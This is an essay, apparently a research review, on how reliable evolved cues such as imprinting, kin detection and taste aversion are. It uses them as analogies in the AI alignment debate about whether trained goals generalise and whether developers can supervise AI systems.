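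Dynomight gives sperm donation as one case where evolved desires fall far short of maximizing descendants. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate wherever he could, and one Dutch donor may have about 1,000 children, but hardly anyone wants to do this. Byrnes likewise observes that people do not offer their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors.

Soares responds to the claim that people still care about reproduction by arguing that loving one's children is different from caring about one's genes. Most parents would still love a child who somehow no longer had a genome, and few people would agree to die and be replaced by something that spread their genes as widely as possible. These examples show convincingly that people are not fitness maximizers. Soares himself distinguishes this from the more disputed claim that an AI which cared about human good only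 in the way people care about fitness would create a bad future.

### Does a large population count as success?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks the argument leaves out the result. Measured by copies of their genes, humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. It does not matter that many individuals have no children, or that few people think about fitness, because the species as a whole has succeeded. Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilizations built by other animals.

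Critics in the comments reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not a larger total number of genes. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but each copy slightly reduces the number of offspring everyone has. The gene will spread through the whole species, even if the species shrinks or dies out as a result. Selection within a species was therefore not favouring a large population, and calling that the goal afterwards means choosing the goal to fit the outcome.

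Cannell answers that humans are not a failure on any reasonable measure, and that the failure people fear from AI is extinction. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a mismatch between goals and selection must end in disaster, but it relies on a single species. The absence of ruins left by other species is also weak evidence, because there would be none if no other species had ever become intelligent enough to build a civilization.

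Byrnes notes that birth rates in most countries are now well below the 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. Several commenters expect selection to correct this eventually, because people who want more children leave more descendants. That would take many generations, and technology could change people's options much faster. An AI system would not be corrected in a similar way unless its developers kept monitoring and retraining it.

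### Selection is not the same as learning

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that comparing AI training to evolution confuses two processes. Natural selection changes a species' genes a little in each generation, while each person learns what to value during their own life, from their rewards and experiences. AI training is more like this learning, because it directly adjusts the system that people will later use.

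People living today learned their values in the modern world, not on the savannah. In Pope's terms, ancient and modern humans are two different "training runs", each in its own environment. The change in human behaviour is therefore not an example of a trained system pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation.

Pope also thinks the sudden growth of human abilities had a cause that AI training lacks. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, in the time natural selection takes one step. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once humans could pass knowledge on through culture, they could suddenly build on all that learning. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so Pope sees no similar pool of lost learning that AI could suddenly start using. He accepts that AI could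 still improve very quickly, for example by doing AI research itself.

This is the most damaging reply to the argument from contraception, but it is weaker against the animal cases. Turtle hatchlings crawl towards light without having to learn to. Selection shaped this response on dark beaches, and hatchlings use it unchanged on bright ones. In that respect, they resemble a trained AI whose weights stay fixed after release. The salmon learned an artificial odour in one environment and later followed it into unfamiliar streams, which shows that learning within a single life can also go wrong in the way Pope says evolution does not illustrate.

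Pope gives good reason to discount evolution as a guide to how quickly AI abilities will grow or how badly AI goals will go wrong, but a learned goal may still fail in a new situation.

### A designer who comes back later

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI development and instead offers a story in which a designer named Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them learning brains and inborn drives such as pain, hunger and a taste for sugar, and adjusts the design until people in ancient Africa behave in ways that increase their fitness. Then she leaves and returns in 2025.

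In this version, Ev represents AI programmers, her choice of drives represents their choice of reward, and a human lifetime represents AI training. The analogy therefore avoids Pope's objection, but Ev is still surprised that people play video games indoors and that some take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. People have changed their environment so much that her tests in Africa no longer predict what they will do.

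Byrnes expects the same from AI systems that can keep discovering things without human help. Each discovery gives them options their developers never tested. In his January 2025 review, he noted that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI systems have since done so, which makes this part of his argument more pressing.

It is unclear from the story whether the surprises would be bad. Byrnes points out that Ev could have wanted to spread human DNA or any molecule that does the same job, and she would have designed the same people either way. If humans later replaced their DNA with something better, she could be horrified or pleased, depending on her aim. Real developers have an advantage over Ev because they can say what they want and check whether they are getting it.

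AI developers can also supervise their systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years, a difference Byrnes calls important. In this respect, a farmer who breeds animals is a closer comparison than natural selection, because the farmer can inspect each generation and stop breeding from dangerous animals.

Some optimists go further and argue that good goals will carry over to new situations better than abilities do. People can judge many things they don't know how to bring about. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI could learn that judgement before it could act on it. Byrnes replies that an AI has to both understand human wishes and stay motivated by them as its ideas and options change. He is mostly pessimistic, largely because he doubts that people will be able to supervise every step of an AI's discoveries. The disagreement is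 now more about how closely people can supervise an AI that knows things they don't than about evolution.

### What would a fair sample of cues look like?

We can't tell how often evolved cues fail from these examples, because they weren't chosen at random. Imprinting, kin detection and taste aversion are famous partly because they seemed to work so well, and turtles on roads are famous because the failure is so striking.

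An invented example shows how misleading such a sample can be. Suppose animals use 1,000 cues and 100 of them have broken down. Researchers notice and report half of the failures, but only 2% of the 900 cues that still work, because a working cue rarely attracts attention. The published record will contain 50 failures and 18 successes. A reader would conclude that about three-quarters of cues fail, when the true figure is a tenth. If researchers preferred to study remarkable successes, the reader would underestimate the failure rate instead.

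*Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with four trays placed beside natural water at sites in western Mexico. Two trays polarized light strongly and two weakly, and one of each pair contained water. At every locality, most of the species present were not attracted to the artificial polarizing surfaces, and some preferred water or colour cues. Behaviour differed little between places with many cars, whose paint polarizes light, and places with few or none. The study was small, with 130 males and six females, and a tray less than a metre long may not imitate a road well. Still, someone who had read only about the mayflies would probably have expected more dragonflies to be fooled, which shows why it is useful to count the animals that do not fall into a trap.

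Published studies may also exaggerate effects. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power* examined 87 meta-analyses in ecology and evolutionary biology and found that studies typically had only about a 15% chance of detecting a real effect. Studies with so little power tend to reach significance only when they overestimate the effect, by an estimated fourfold on average. This is a reason for caution about both impressive successes and impressive failures.

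To get a fairer sample, researchers would choose species at random and list the cues each one uses to find food, mates and places to live, before knowing which cues still work. They would then measure each cue's validity in something close to the ancestral environment and again in the present one. They would also need to record how much the environment had changed, because a cue that still works after a small change may fail after a large one.

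They would also have to measure the damage. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, say the damage from a trap depends on four factors: how often animals encounter it, how likely they are to choose it, how much the choice harms them, and how well the species can withstand that harm. An irresistible trap that animals rarely encounter may do less damage than a weakly attractive one they encounter every day.

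Even this sample would leave out species that died out because their cues failed, so it would make evolved cues look somewhat more reliable than they were. AI developers can avoid this problem by training many models on different proxy cues, deciding in advance how to test them, and reporting the results for every model, whether or not it failed.

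## Which features of the environment make a cue reliable?

Nobody has a fair sample of evolved cues, so the share that fail is unknown, but researchers can still work out what a cue needs to succeed. Eight conditions seem to matter, though the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers tested some by changing the condition and watching how the animals responded. Others come from mathematical models. A few rest only on comparing cues that stayed reliable with cues that failed, which is weaker evidence because anyone can find some difference between two cases after the fact.

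### How likely is a housemate to be a sibling?

The most basic condition for a reliable cue is high validity in the place where the animal learns. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what validity depends on. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 5% of the children a girl knows are her siblings. She shares a household with 95% of her siblings and with 3% of the other children. The probability that a housemate is her sibling is

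P(sibling | housemate) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.03) = 0.0475 / 0.076 = 0.625.

Sharing a household raises the probability that a child is her sibling from 5% to 62.5%. Because most children are not her siblings, excluding non-siblings from the household improves the cue more than including every sibling. The probability would rise only to 64% if all her siblings lived with her, but to 83% if the share of non-siblings living with her fell from 3% to 1%.

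If the adults replace households with communal nurseries and assign children at random, the girl lives with 15% of her siblings and 15% of other children. The validity falls to 0.05, which is the chance that a child picked at random is her sibling. If the adults sort children by age instead, siblings will rarely live together, because they are rarely the same age. If her nursery then holds 3% of her siblings and 15% of other children, the validity is about 0.01, so a nursery-mate is less likely to be her sibling than a child picked at random.

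An animal's own behaviour can also make a cue more reliable. Al-Shawaf (2025), in *Beyond the Evolution Versus Learning Fallacy*, gives the example of rats, which leave long gaps between meals, making it easier to tell which food made them ill.

### Fruit flies that evolved to learn from the better cue

Experimenters can test whether reliability matters by controlling it over many generations. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens did this with fruit flies in an experiment published in 2014. The flies first encountered quinine, a bitter chemical they dislike, together with a particular colour and smell. They then chose between two places to lay their eggs, which differed in both colour and smell. Quinine marked the kind of site where eggs would not survive, so flies that learned to avoid that kind of site left more offspring.

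The experimenters created four environments. In the first, colour always showed which site to avoid, while smell was right only half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two sites. In the second, smell was reliable and colour was not. In the third, both cues were reliable, and in the fourth, both were unreliable. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), an account by a bat biologist, reports ten populations in each environment.

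After 40 generations, flies from populations where only smell had been reliable had become better at learning to connect quinine with smell and worse at learning to connect it with colour. Flies from populations where only colour had been reliable had become better at learning about colour. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), the thesis in which the work first appeared, reports the same pattern.

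This is strong evidence because the researchers only set up the environments and waited to see whether selection would produce the learning abilities they had predicted. They did not choose the flies that learned best about colour and breed from them. Stephens explains this difference between experimental evolution and artificial selection in *Evolutionary explanation for why some lessons more easily learned than others* (2014). The result shows that prepared learning can evolve from differences in reliability alone, but not that rats acquired their readiness to blame tastes for illness in the same way.

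An earlier experiment in the thesis examined whether flies should learn at all. Over 30 generations, Dunlap-Lehtilä varied how reliable the flies' experience was and how constant the best action stayed. Both mattered, and the effect of each depended on the other. Learning helps when the best action changes and experience reliably shows the change. If the best action is always the same, an inborn response is enough, and if it changes but experience is unreliable, learning doesn't help.

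### Limits on what an animal can connect

The flies had only two kinds of cue to choose from, but a wild animal encounters thousands. Rats readily associate illness with tastes, and a restriction like this rules out most other cues. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* notes that this suits natural conditions, where illness is much more likely to be connected with a taste than with a light or a sound.

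The flower-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* shows both the benefit and the drawback of relying on location. It drinks from flowers that stay in one place, and it learns the location of food almost at once. In one experiment, food was always behind the same one of two very different shapes, and the experimenters swapped the shapes between left and right. The bats needed more than 5,000 trials to choose correctly 85% of the time, because they could not ignore which side the food had been on. When the experimenters moved the bats to another room, the bats lost what they had learned.

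Natterer's bat, which hunts insects, behaves in the opposite way. After one bat accidentally slid into a round bowl of mealworms, it attacked the empty round bowl 20 times and a square bowl full of rustling mealworms only twice. Other researchers then trained four more bats of this species to connect a shape with food. *"Prepared learning" in bats* attributes the contrast to diet, since flowers stay still and insects move. This explanation is plausible but not well established, because researchers have tested only a few species.

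A restriction can also start loose and tighten with experience. Al-Shawaf describes vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Infants sometimes give the eagle call for a harmless bird, but never for a snake or a land mammal. They learn from experience which birds are dangerous.

Chicks' inborn preferences affect how fast they imprint on a particular object. *Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* reports that chicks clearly preferred red after one day with a red object, but only slightly preferred yellow after one day with a yellow object. After five days, the two colours gave similar results. The paper accounts for most of these differences with a model in which imprinting updates the preferences chicks hatch with. The model fits worst for the chicks that spent one day with yellow, whose preferences hardly varied.

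Inferring a species' history from what it learns easily today is risky. In *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, Burns and Saltz (2024) compared the fruit fly *Drosophila sechellia*, which lives almost entirely on one toxic fruit, with its close relative *Drosophila simulans*, which eats many kinds. Each fly chose between two flavours of food or between two patterns, stripes and zigzags. The experimenters then added quinine to one option, removed it, and let the fly choose again.

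*D. simulans* showed no sign of learning in any version of the test, although other researchers have taught it to avoid smells paired with an electric shock. *D. sechellia* learned to avoid a flavour paired with quinine, as expected, but unexpectedly became more attracted to a pattern paired with quinine. The results fit the idea that learning about tastes and learning about sights can evolve separately, but they would be hard to predict from what each species eats. Dunlap and Stephens could explain their flies' abilities because they had controlled 40 generations of the flies' history.

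### When should an animal learn?

A cue's reliability can change as an animal grows up. The nearest large moving object to a newly hatched chick is nearly always its mother, but a week later it may be any hen in the flock. An animal that learned only while the cue was most reliable would make fewer mistakes. The evidence that selection favours this timing comes mainly from models.

*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model that Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan published in 2011 and that much later work builds on. A young animal lives in one of two environments, such as a safe one or a dangerous one, but does not know which. It inherits an initial estimate based on its ancestors' experience. At each step, it either samples a cue or builds part of a body suited to one of the environments. Its fitness depends on how well its finished body matches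 the environment. In this model, the best strategy is to sample first and build later, so experience has the most influence early in life.

Al-Shawaf also reports that the animals in the model spend longest learning when cues are moderately informative. Useless cues are not worth sampling, and an animal needs only a few cues if they are very good.

In the 2011 model, cues stay equally reliable throughout development. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021) lets their reliability vary. Its simulated animals develop over 20 periods. In each period, an animal receives a cue, uses Bayes' theorem to update its estimate of which environment it is in, and then either builds traits suited to one environment or waits. It cannot undo what it has built. Cue reliability ranges from 0.55 to 0.95, and a cue with a reliability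 of 0.5 would be useless.

An animal that starts with no idea which environment it is in becomes 95% confident after a single cue with a reliability of 0.95. If the reliability were 0.55, it would need 15 agreeing cues in a row to become equally confident.

To find out when experience mattered most, Walasek and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of identical twins, separated them at different ages, and gave them opposite cues from then on. The more the twins differed as adults, the more open to experience they must have been when they were separated. When cues became less reliable with age, a sensitive period evolved only at the start of life. It could evolve around the middle of development if the cues' reliability increased with age, or rose and then fell.

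The later sensitive period appears only when the measure adjusts for how little time late-separated twins have left to grow apart. In absolute terms, early experience had the largest effect under every pattern of cue reliability. Even when cues kept becoming more reliable to the end, adjusted sensitivity peaked midway, because by then many animals had received enough consistent cues to be confident.

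Imprinting only loosely fits the case of declining reliability. The models describe an animal working out what kind of environment it is in, whereas a chick is learning which individual to follow. Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019), in *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, note that all the models they know of concern environments that vary. They call for models of brain systems adapted to things every member of a species can expect to encounter, and a mother at hatching is one of those.

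Frankenhuis and Walasek also list reasons other than changes in a cue's reliability for a sensitive period to evolve. A cue may be available only at some ages, the information may be more useful at some ages, or staying open to experience may be a greater disadvantage at some ages. Chicks could have a short sensitive period for any of these reasons. Some evidence from real animals suggests that the period lasts until the animal has the information it needs. Young zebra finches normally learn their song from an adult, and those without a tutor remain able to learn for longer.

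Other models allow early choices to be reversed or the environment to change. *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022) reports that an environment that changes during development favours periods of extra sensitivity, but not critical periods, after which experience has no effect. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* models animals that can dismantle traits they have built. In the model, cues affect building most at the start of life and dismantling most about halfway through development. This resembles the chick that attaches to a box and later switches to a hen, although the model is not about imprinting.

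*The evolution of sensitive periods beyond early ontogeny* (2025), a review of models and experiments, concludes that researchers know little about why selection favours early sensitive periods for some traits and later ones for others.

### A second cue

Even in the invented household, more than a third of the girl's housemates are not her siblings. A second cue can remove most of this uncertainty. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the cue is among siblings than among other children. Multiplying the odds by this ratio updates them.

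A probability of 0.625 equals odds of 5 to 3. Suppose a second cue, such as seeing her mother nurse the other child, is 20 times more common with siblings. The odds become 100 to 3, a probability of about 0.97. The table shows the same calculation for the two kinds of nursery.

| Who lives together | Probability of kinship from shared residence | Probability with the second cue as well |
|---|---|---|
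| Family households | 0.625 | 0.97 |
| Nurseries filled at random | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Nurseries sorted by age | 0.01 | 0.17 |

In the randomly filled nursery, shared residence no longer carries any information about kinship, so only the second cue is useful. The main benefit of having two cues is that one can still work after the other has failed.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the cues are independent, meaning that having one cue doesn't make the other more likely, either among siblings or among other children. If the girl's mother nursed every child in the household, related or not, seeing her nurse a child wouldn't help the girl tell whether that child was her sibling. The cues also have to fail separately. Kibbutz nurseries housed unrelated children together and had trained caregivers take the mothers' place, so one change weakened both cues.

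Belding's ground squirrels use more independent cues. Al-Shawaf describes how sisters raised apart recognise each other by smell and fight less than unrelated squirrels do. The squirrels are also less aggressive towards any animal they shared a nest with, related or not. A squirrel separated from its sister can still recognise her by smell, and an unrelated pup moved into the nest wrongly triggers only the response to nestmates.

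A very good cue can make a weaker one unnecessary. If seeing maternal care had a likelihood ratio of 2,000, it alone would raise the probability of kinship from 0.05 to 0.99, and the household cue would then add less than 0.01. This may be why years of living together made no difference to the people Lieberman and colleagues surveyed when the maternal cue was present.

The case for several cues therefore rests on probability theory and on comparisons between species. The survey supports the idea that people combine two cues, but no experiment has raised children with only one of them.

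### When is the evidence strong enough to act on?

A probability of kinship doesn't settle what to do. As in the earlier rule for when responding to a cue pays, the answer also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the other person is a relative, C_miss the cost of mating with a relative, and C_false the cost of avoiding someone who is not one. Avoidance is the better choice when the expected cost of missing a relative is higher than that of a needless avoidance:

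p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, which is the same as p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If mating with a relative is nine times as harmful as needlessly avoiding an unrelated person, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Someone should then avoid mating even with a person who is probably unrelated, as long as the chance of kinship is above one in ten. Household members are easily above this threshold. Shared residence alone does not put nursery-mates above it, but adding the second cue does, in both kinds of nursery.

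Because some errors do more harm than others, the damage is also limited when a crude cue fails. Suppose a girl in the randomly filled nursery still avoids everyone she lives with, as she would in a household. If a needless avoidance does one unit of harm, the expected harm to her is 0.95 units per person, only half a unit more than the 0.45 if she avoided nobody. In the household, the same habit reduced the expected harm by more than five units per person, from 5.625 to 0.375.

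The threshold should be lower for individuals who would lose more from inbreeding. Bressan and Kramer (2015), in *Human kin detection*, argue that women lose more than men, because pregnancy and breastfeeding use the mother's resources and women have fewer opportunities to reproduce. They cite studies in which women were more averse than men to people they had lived with as children. However, Lieberman and Lobel's kibbutz survey found the effect only in men, so the evidence for this prediction is mixed.

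The threshold is mathematical, but researchers have tested the reasoning behind it on animals. In *An experimental analysis of receiver economics*, McLinn and Stephens gave captive blue jays a feeding problem in which a signal could help them choose between two options. The signal's value depended jointly on how reliable it was, what the birds gave up to use it, and how uncertain they were about what to do without it.

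Harmful mistakes also have to happen often enough for selection to act on them. *The evolution of incest avoidance mechanisms* describes some birds that mate with siblings from other years' broods as readily as with any other bird. These birds disperse so far from the nest that their chance of meeting such a sibling is below one in a thousand. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, likewise conclude that prepared learning depends on both how often an event occurs and how reliable the cue is.

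### A cause behind the correlation

A cue is more likely to stay valid if some cause keeps it correlated with the target, because a correlation without such a cause could disappear at any time. Children in one household tend to be siblings because mothers usually raise the children they give birth to. As long as mothers do this, sharing a household will remain a valid cue of siblinghood, even after a move to a new climate or a change of diet.

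The fruit flies show that a readiness to learn can evolve without a natural cause linking the cue to its consequence. The experimenters chose which colour to pair with quinine, and the flies adapted to that pairing. The pairing lasted only because the experimenters maintained it for 40 generations, whereas in the wild a natural cause has to keep it stable.

When the target causes the cue, an animal that follows the cue will rarely miss the target, but it will avoid false alarms only if hardly anything else can produce the same cue. A cue can therefore lose its validity even while the causal link holds. For example, a mayfly that follows polarized light will rarely overlook a pond, but it may still land on a road, which also polarizes light.

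Nursing meets this stricter requirement fairly well, because a woman normally produces milk only after giving birth. Sickness after a meal meets it less well, because chemotherapy can also cause nausea, and patients can then come to dislike food that didn't make them sick. The argument for this requirement is based only on comparing cases like these.

### Responses that stop at enough

Some cues produce a response with a natural limit. A chick beside its hen gains nothing by getting closer, and a rat that has refused a food cannot refuse it any further, but a mayfly's attraction to polarized light has no such limit.

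Suppose that, as in the invented valley, one polarizing surface in ten is a road and roads polarize light more strongly than water. If the surfaces are randomly distributed, a mayfly that landed on the first one it met would choose a road 10% of the time. A mayfly that compared n surfaces and chose the most strongly polarizing one would choose a road whenever the n surfaces included one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 41% for five surfaces, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty. Accepting any cue that is strong enough, rather than seeking the strongest, also means that others gain less by deliberately exaggerating the cue.

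A person who avoided every partner with the slightest sign of kinship would rule out some good ones. Bressan and Kramer cite a study in which couples who were third or fourth cousins had more reproductive success than couples who were more closely or more distantly related.

No experiment has compared two versions of one species, one that stops searching once a cue is strong enough and one that seeks the strongest cue. Support for the condition comes from the arithmetic and from the contrast between cases such as chicks and mayflies.

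### An adult life that matches the lesson

An animal that learns a preference early and keeps it benefits only if the preference still suits its environment when it is grown. Suppose food is either plentiful or scarce, with a 10% chance each year of switching from one to the other. After 15 years, the chance that conditions match those of infancy is only 52%, so early experience is almost useless for predicting them. If the yearly chance of switching is 1%, the chance of a match is 87%.

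Frankenhuis and Walasek report that, in models of long-lived species, using early experience to prepare for adult conditions helps only if conditions are very stable and early cues are very accurate. Otherwise, the animal does better to ignore the cues and rely on what its ancestors usually encountered. In the forests where some macaques live, for example, the food supply in infancy hardly predicts the supply in adulthood. Short-lived animals can rely on early cues more easily. If a pregnant field cricket meets a predatory spider, her offspring develop defences against spiders, which they need just days later in the same place.

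Imprinting and kin detection avoid most of this problem because the animal is learning facts that don't change. A chick's mother stays the same hen and a sister remains a sister for life, so an early lesson can safely last for decades. A food's safety is less permanent because fruit ripens and plants vary, so it may be useful that taste aversions can fade.

The adult environment also has to resemble the one in which the response evolved. The simulated animals in these models use the correct reliability for each cue because their lineage has adapted to it. Real animals may misjudge a cue's reliability once people change the environment, for example by building nurseries or paving roads. The evidence for this comes partly from models and partly from the many evolutionary traps that people have created by accident.

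### How the three animal cases compare

The table shows how each condition applies to the three main cases. Imprinting depends most on timing, taste aversion on restricted associations, and kin detection on combining cues.

| Condition | Main support | Imprinting | Kin detection by shared childhood | Taste aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High validity where learning happens | Experiment (fruit flies) | High in a nest, low in an incubator | High in family households, low in communal nurseries | High when food is the usual cause of sickness |
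| A cause behind the correlation | Comparison of cases | The hen sits on the eggs until they hatch | Mothers usually raise the children they bear | Poison causes the sickness |
| Learning at the time of highest validity | Models | Yes, in roughly the first three days | Unclear, since starting age and years together are hard to separate | Not tied to an age, but strongest for new foods |
| Restricted associations | Experiment (fruit flies, rats) | Partly, through attraction to heads and animal-like motion | Probably, since only a few cues seem to count | Yes, mainly tastes in rats |
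| Several independent cues | Probability theory, comparison of cases | Partly, since McCabe notes that several senses can be involved | Yes, maternal care and shared residence | Partly, since a food's look can add to its taste |
| Unequal costs of error | Mathematics, with some support from blue jays | Yes, because a chick alone is likely to die | Yes, because inbreeding harms children | Yes, because poison costs more than a missed meal |
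| A response that stops at enough | Arithmetic, comparison of cases | Yes, staying close | Yes, losing sexual interest | Yes, refusing the food |
| A matching adult environment | Models, comparison of cases | Yes, unless another species raises the chick | Yes in families, no if adults pair unrelated housemates | Usually, though a food's safety can change |

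## How can an inborn cue attach to a concept learned later?

Even a perfectly reliable cue cannot produce the right preference unless the animal's brain connects it to the right concept. Within days of hatching, a chick can recognise one particular hen from several angles, and it wants to be near her. The neurons that represent her came to do so through experience, and different neurons represent the hen in another chick. The chick's genes were fixed before this learning, so they cannot specify that those particular neurons should connect to the desire to approach.

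To learn the connection, the chick needs a signal that marks some responses as right and others as wrong, and some part of its brain has to produce that signal. Saying that the chick learns the connection therefore explains little by itself. Byrnes, who wrote the story about the designer Ev, treats this as a case of the "symbol grounding problem", the question of how symbols get connected to what they stand for. In his human example, an acquaintance makes a political remark that implies you are stupid, and it hurts. Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked is inborn, yet here it responds to a thought that depends on grammar, politics and knowledge of the acquaintance, all of which you had to learn.

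### Turner's argument that genes cannot reach learned concepts

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner compared the genes' position to an AI developer's. Suppose a developer wants an AI to care about trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree during training, but before training nobody knows which parts of the network will hold it or in what form. So the developer can't write a program in advance that works out from the network's internal activity how many trees the AI thinks there are.

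Turner thinks the same obstacle prevents genes from detecting when people think about death and making them afraid of it. He says the same of thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, being swindled and one's own family. But genes can specify a circuit that responds to raw sensation, because the nerves from the eye arrive at a predictable place. On this view, genes could specify a detector for cute faces but not one for the idea of a baby.

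Turner uses the case of people born blind to argue against the idea that concepts develop in roughly the same place in everyone, where an inborn circuit could find them. Their brains develop very different functional areas, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would probably miss it, but blind people care about others as much as anyone does. This is good evidence against a fixed location for that concept, though it doesn't rule out a circuit that finds the concept in some more flexible way.

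Critics have suggested that genes might in effect encode a few rough examples of, say, a tree, and the brain could then connect the inborn response to whichever neurons react most strongly to them. They also point out that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, the part of the brain where most human concepts seem to form. If the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, the concept of a man with a knife will come to activate the old fear circuits without any special wiring.

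Turner accepts that some such route is possible but doubts that it explains much. His personal estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events was under 4%, rose to 8% after a discussion, and then fell to 3%. The second suggestion also seems compatible with much of what he believes, since it involves the concept becoming connected to fear through learning.

Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, adds an argument based on the size of the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording even one bit about each would take 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. So genes cannot list the brain's connections one by one. They could still specify a lot of orderly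 structure, just as a short computer program can draw an enormous pattern, so the argument limits only how much arbitrary detail can be inborn.

### Do heritable values refute it?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that Turner and Pope revived the idea of the mind as a blank slate. He cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. Average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Miller lists political, religious and moral values among the moderately heritable traits.

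He also points out that genetic influence often grows with age. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.8 in adulthood, and one study found that the heritability of helpful behaviour rose between ages two and seven. If genes only set up a few simple drives before birth and experience did the rest, one might expect genetic influence to shrink with age.

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. It doesn't show how the genes act. Suppose a bakery invents a very sweet pastry, and people with a certain gene find sweetness more pleasant than others do. Liking the pastry will be heritable, although no gene can specify a pastry that didn't exist last year. Byrnes makes the same point about his own fondness for a brand of chocolate and a river near his home. He also isn't surprised that heritability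 rises with age, because people need time to come across the ideas and ways of life that suit their inborn drives.

So Miller's evidence refutes a blank slate but not Turner's argument. Pope says he would have guessed that values are about 50% heritable, and that his claim is about how genes influence them. A more direct test would be to look for a genetic difference that changes only how people think about a single concept, such as power. Finding one would suggest that genes can act on single concepts.

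Miller also objects that Turner's reasoning would rule out genes building a spine or a retina, since genes have no access to those either. The comparison seems to fail because a spine grows in the same place in every embryo, whereas a concept's location in the brain depends on the individual's experience. But Miller is right that much of the brain's organisation is inherited, including parts of the cortex, and Byrnes agrees that genes determine the cortex's large-scale wiring.

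### Byrnes's model of imprinting

If genes can link a response to a sensation but not to a concept, the inborn response must somehow become attached to a concept learned later. Byrnes has sketched a four-step model of how this could happen in a gosling, most recently revised in January 2026.

1. A part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes contains a crude inborn detector, which responds to anything roughly like a mother. It must be very crude, since boots can set it off.
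2. During the sensitive period, which Byrnes takes to be 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the detector sends a teaching signal to a second circuit, a learned predictor. This circuit receives whatever the rest of the brain is representing at that moment. The signal adjusts it so that the same pattern will produce a high "mother" score in future.
3. When the sensitive period ends, the adjustments stop for good.
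4. The predictor's score travels along a fixed pathway to the parts of the brain that control reward. The gosling then finds it rewarding to be near the familiar object, to look at it, and to plan how to reach it.

Genes have to specify the detector, the timing and the pathway out of the predictor. The teaching signal strengthens whichever neurons are active when the mother is there, so genes don't have to specify which ones will represent her.

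Suppose a chick's brain has learned to represent three things: a red comb, brown feathers and grass. The predictor gives each a weight, starting at zero, and its score is the sum of the weights of whatever is in view. The score should be 1 when the hen stands on the grass, because the detector fires, and 0 when the grass is empty, because it doesn't. Training will set the weights to 0.5 for the comb, 0.5 for the feathers and 0 for grass. The result would be the same if the three signals arrived on different nerves in a different order.

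The example also shows that the chick needs moments without its mother. If it saw grass only with the hen standing on it, each weight would end at one third, and an empty lawn would score a third as much as the hen.

Byrnes thinks the same parts could produce other social responses. In his sketch of young children's fear of strangers, an inborn detector for nearby adults triggers fear by default, and a learned predictor cancels the fear once the child expects comfort from that person. He has also guessed that the Westermarck effect might work somewhat like imprinting. In the two-cue model, the sight of one's mother nursing a baby could be the teaching signal. The predictor would then have to learn the baby's identity rather than its appearance, because the baby will have grown up and look different by the time sexual attraction matters.

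### Does the model fit real chicks?

Byrnes calls his account of imprinting speculative and says he has not read the research on it deeply. He offers it as practice in thinking about such mechanisms, so it is fair to check how well it fits the experimental results.

Some findings in chicks fit the idea that an inborn cue guides later learning. Destroying the brain region that stores a chick's memory of its imprinting object abolished the preference for a box but only weakened the preference for a stuffed fowl, as expected if a crude detector and a learned predictor both affect behaviour. Miura and Matsushima's chicks learned a colour better when it came with animal-like motion, perhaps because their inborn attraction to such motion supplied the teaching signal.

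Chicks attached to a box often come to prefer a hen, which fits badly with the third step. If nothing can adjust the predictor after the sensitive period, these chicks should stay attached to the box. Byrnes accepts that the crude detector might go on influencing behaviour directly, which could account for the shift. The inborn preference for hens takes time to reach full strength, so it might eventually outweigh the learned preference for the box.

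An inborn preference for hen-like objects could not explain why some chicks switched from one coloured ball to another, because neither ball looks like a hen. Those chicks must have learned something new without losing their first preference, which later came back. A chick probably stores several competing attachments and keeps learning, but more slowly, after the sensitive period. When that period ends also depends on whether the chick has found anything to imprint on, so it does not end at a fixed age. A model of imprinting with these changes no longer guarantees that what a chick learns first is permanent.

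### Cannell's version, in which the crude detector retires

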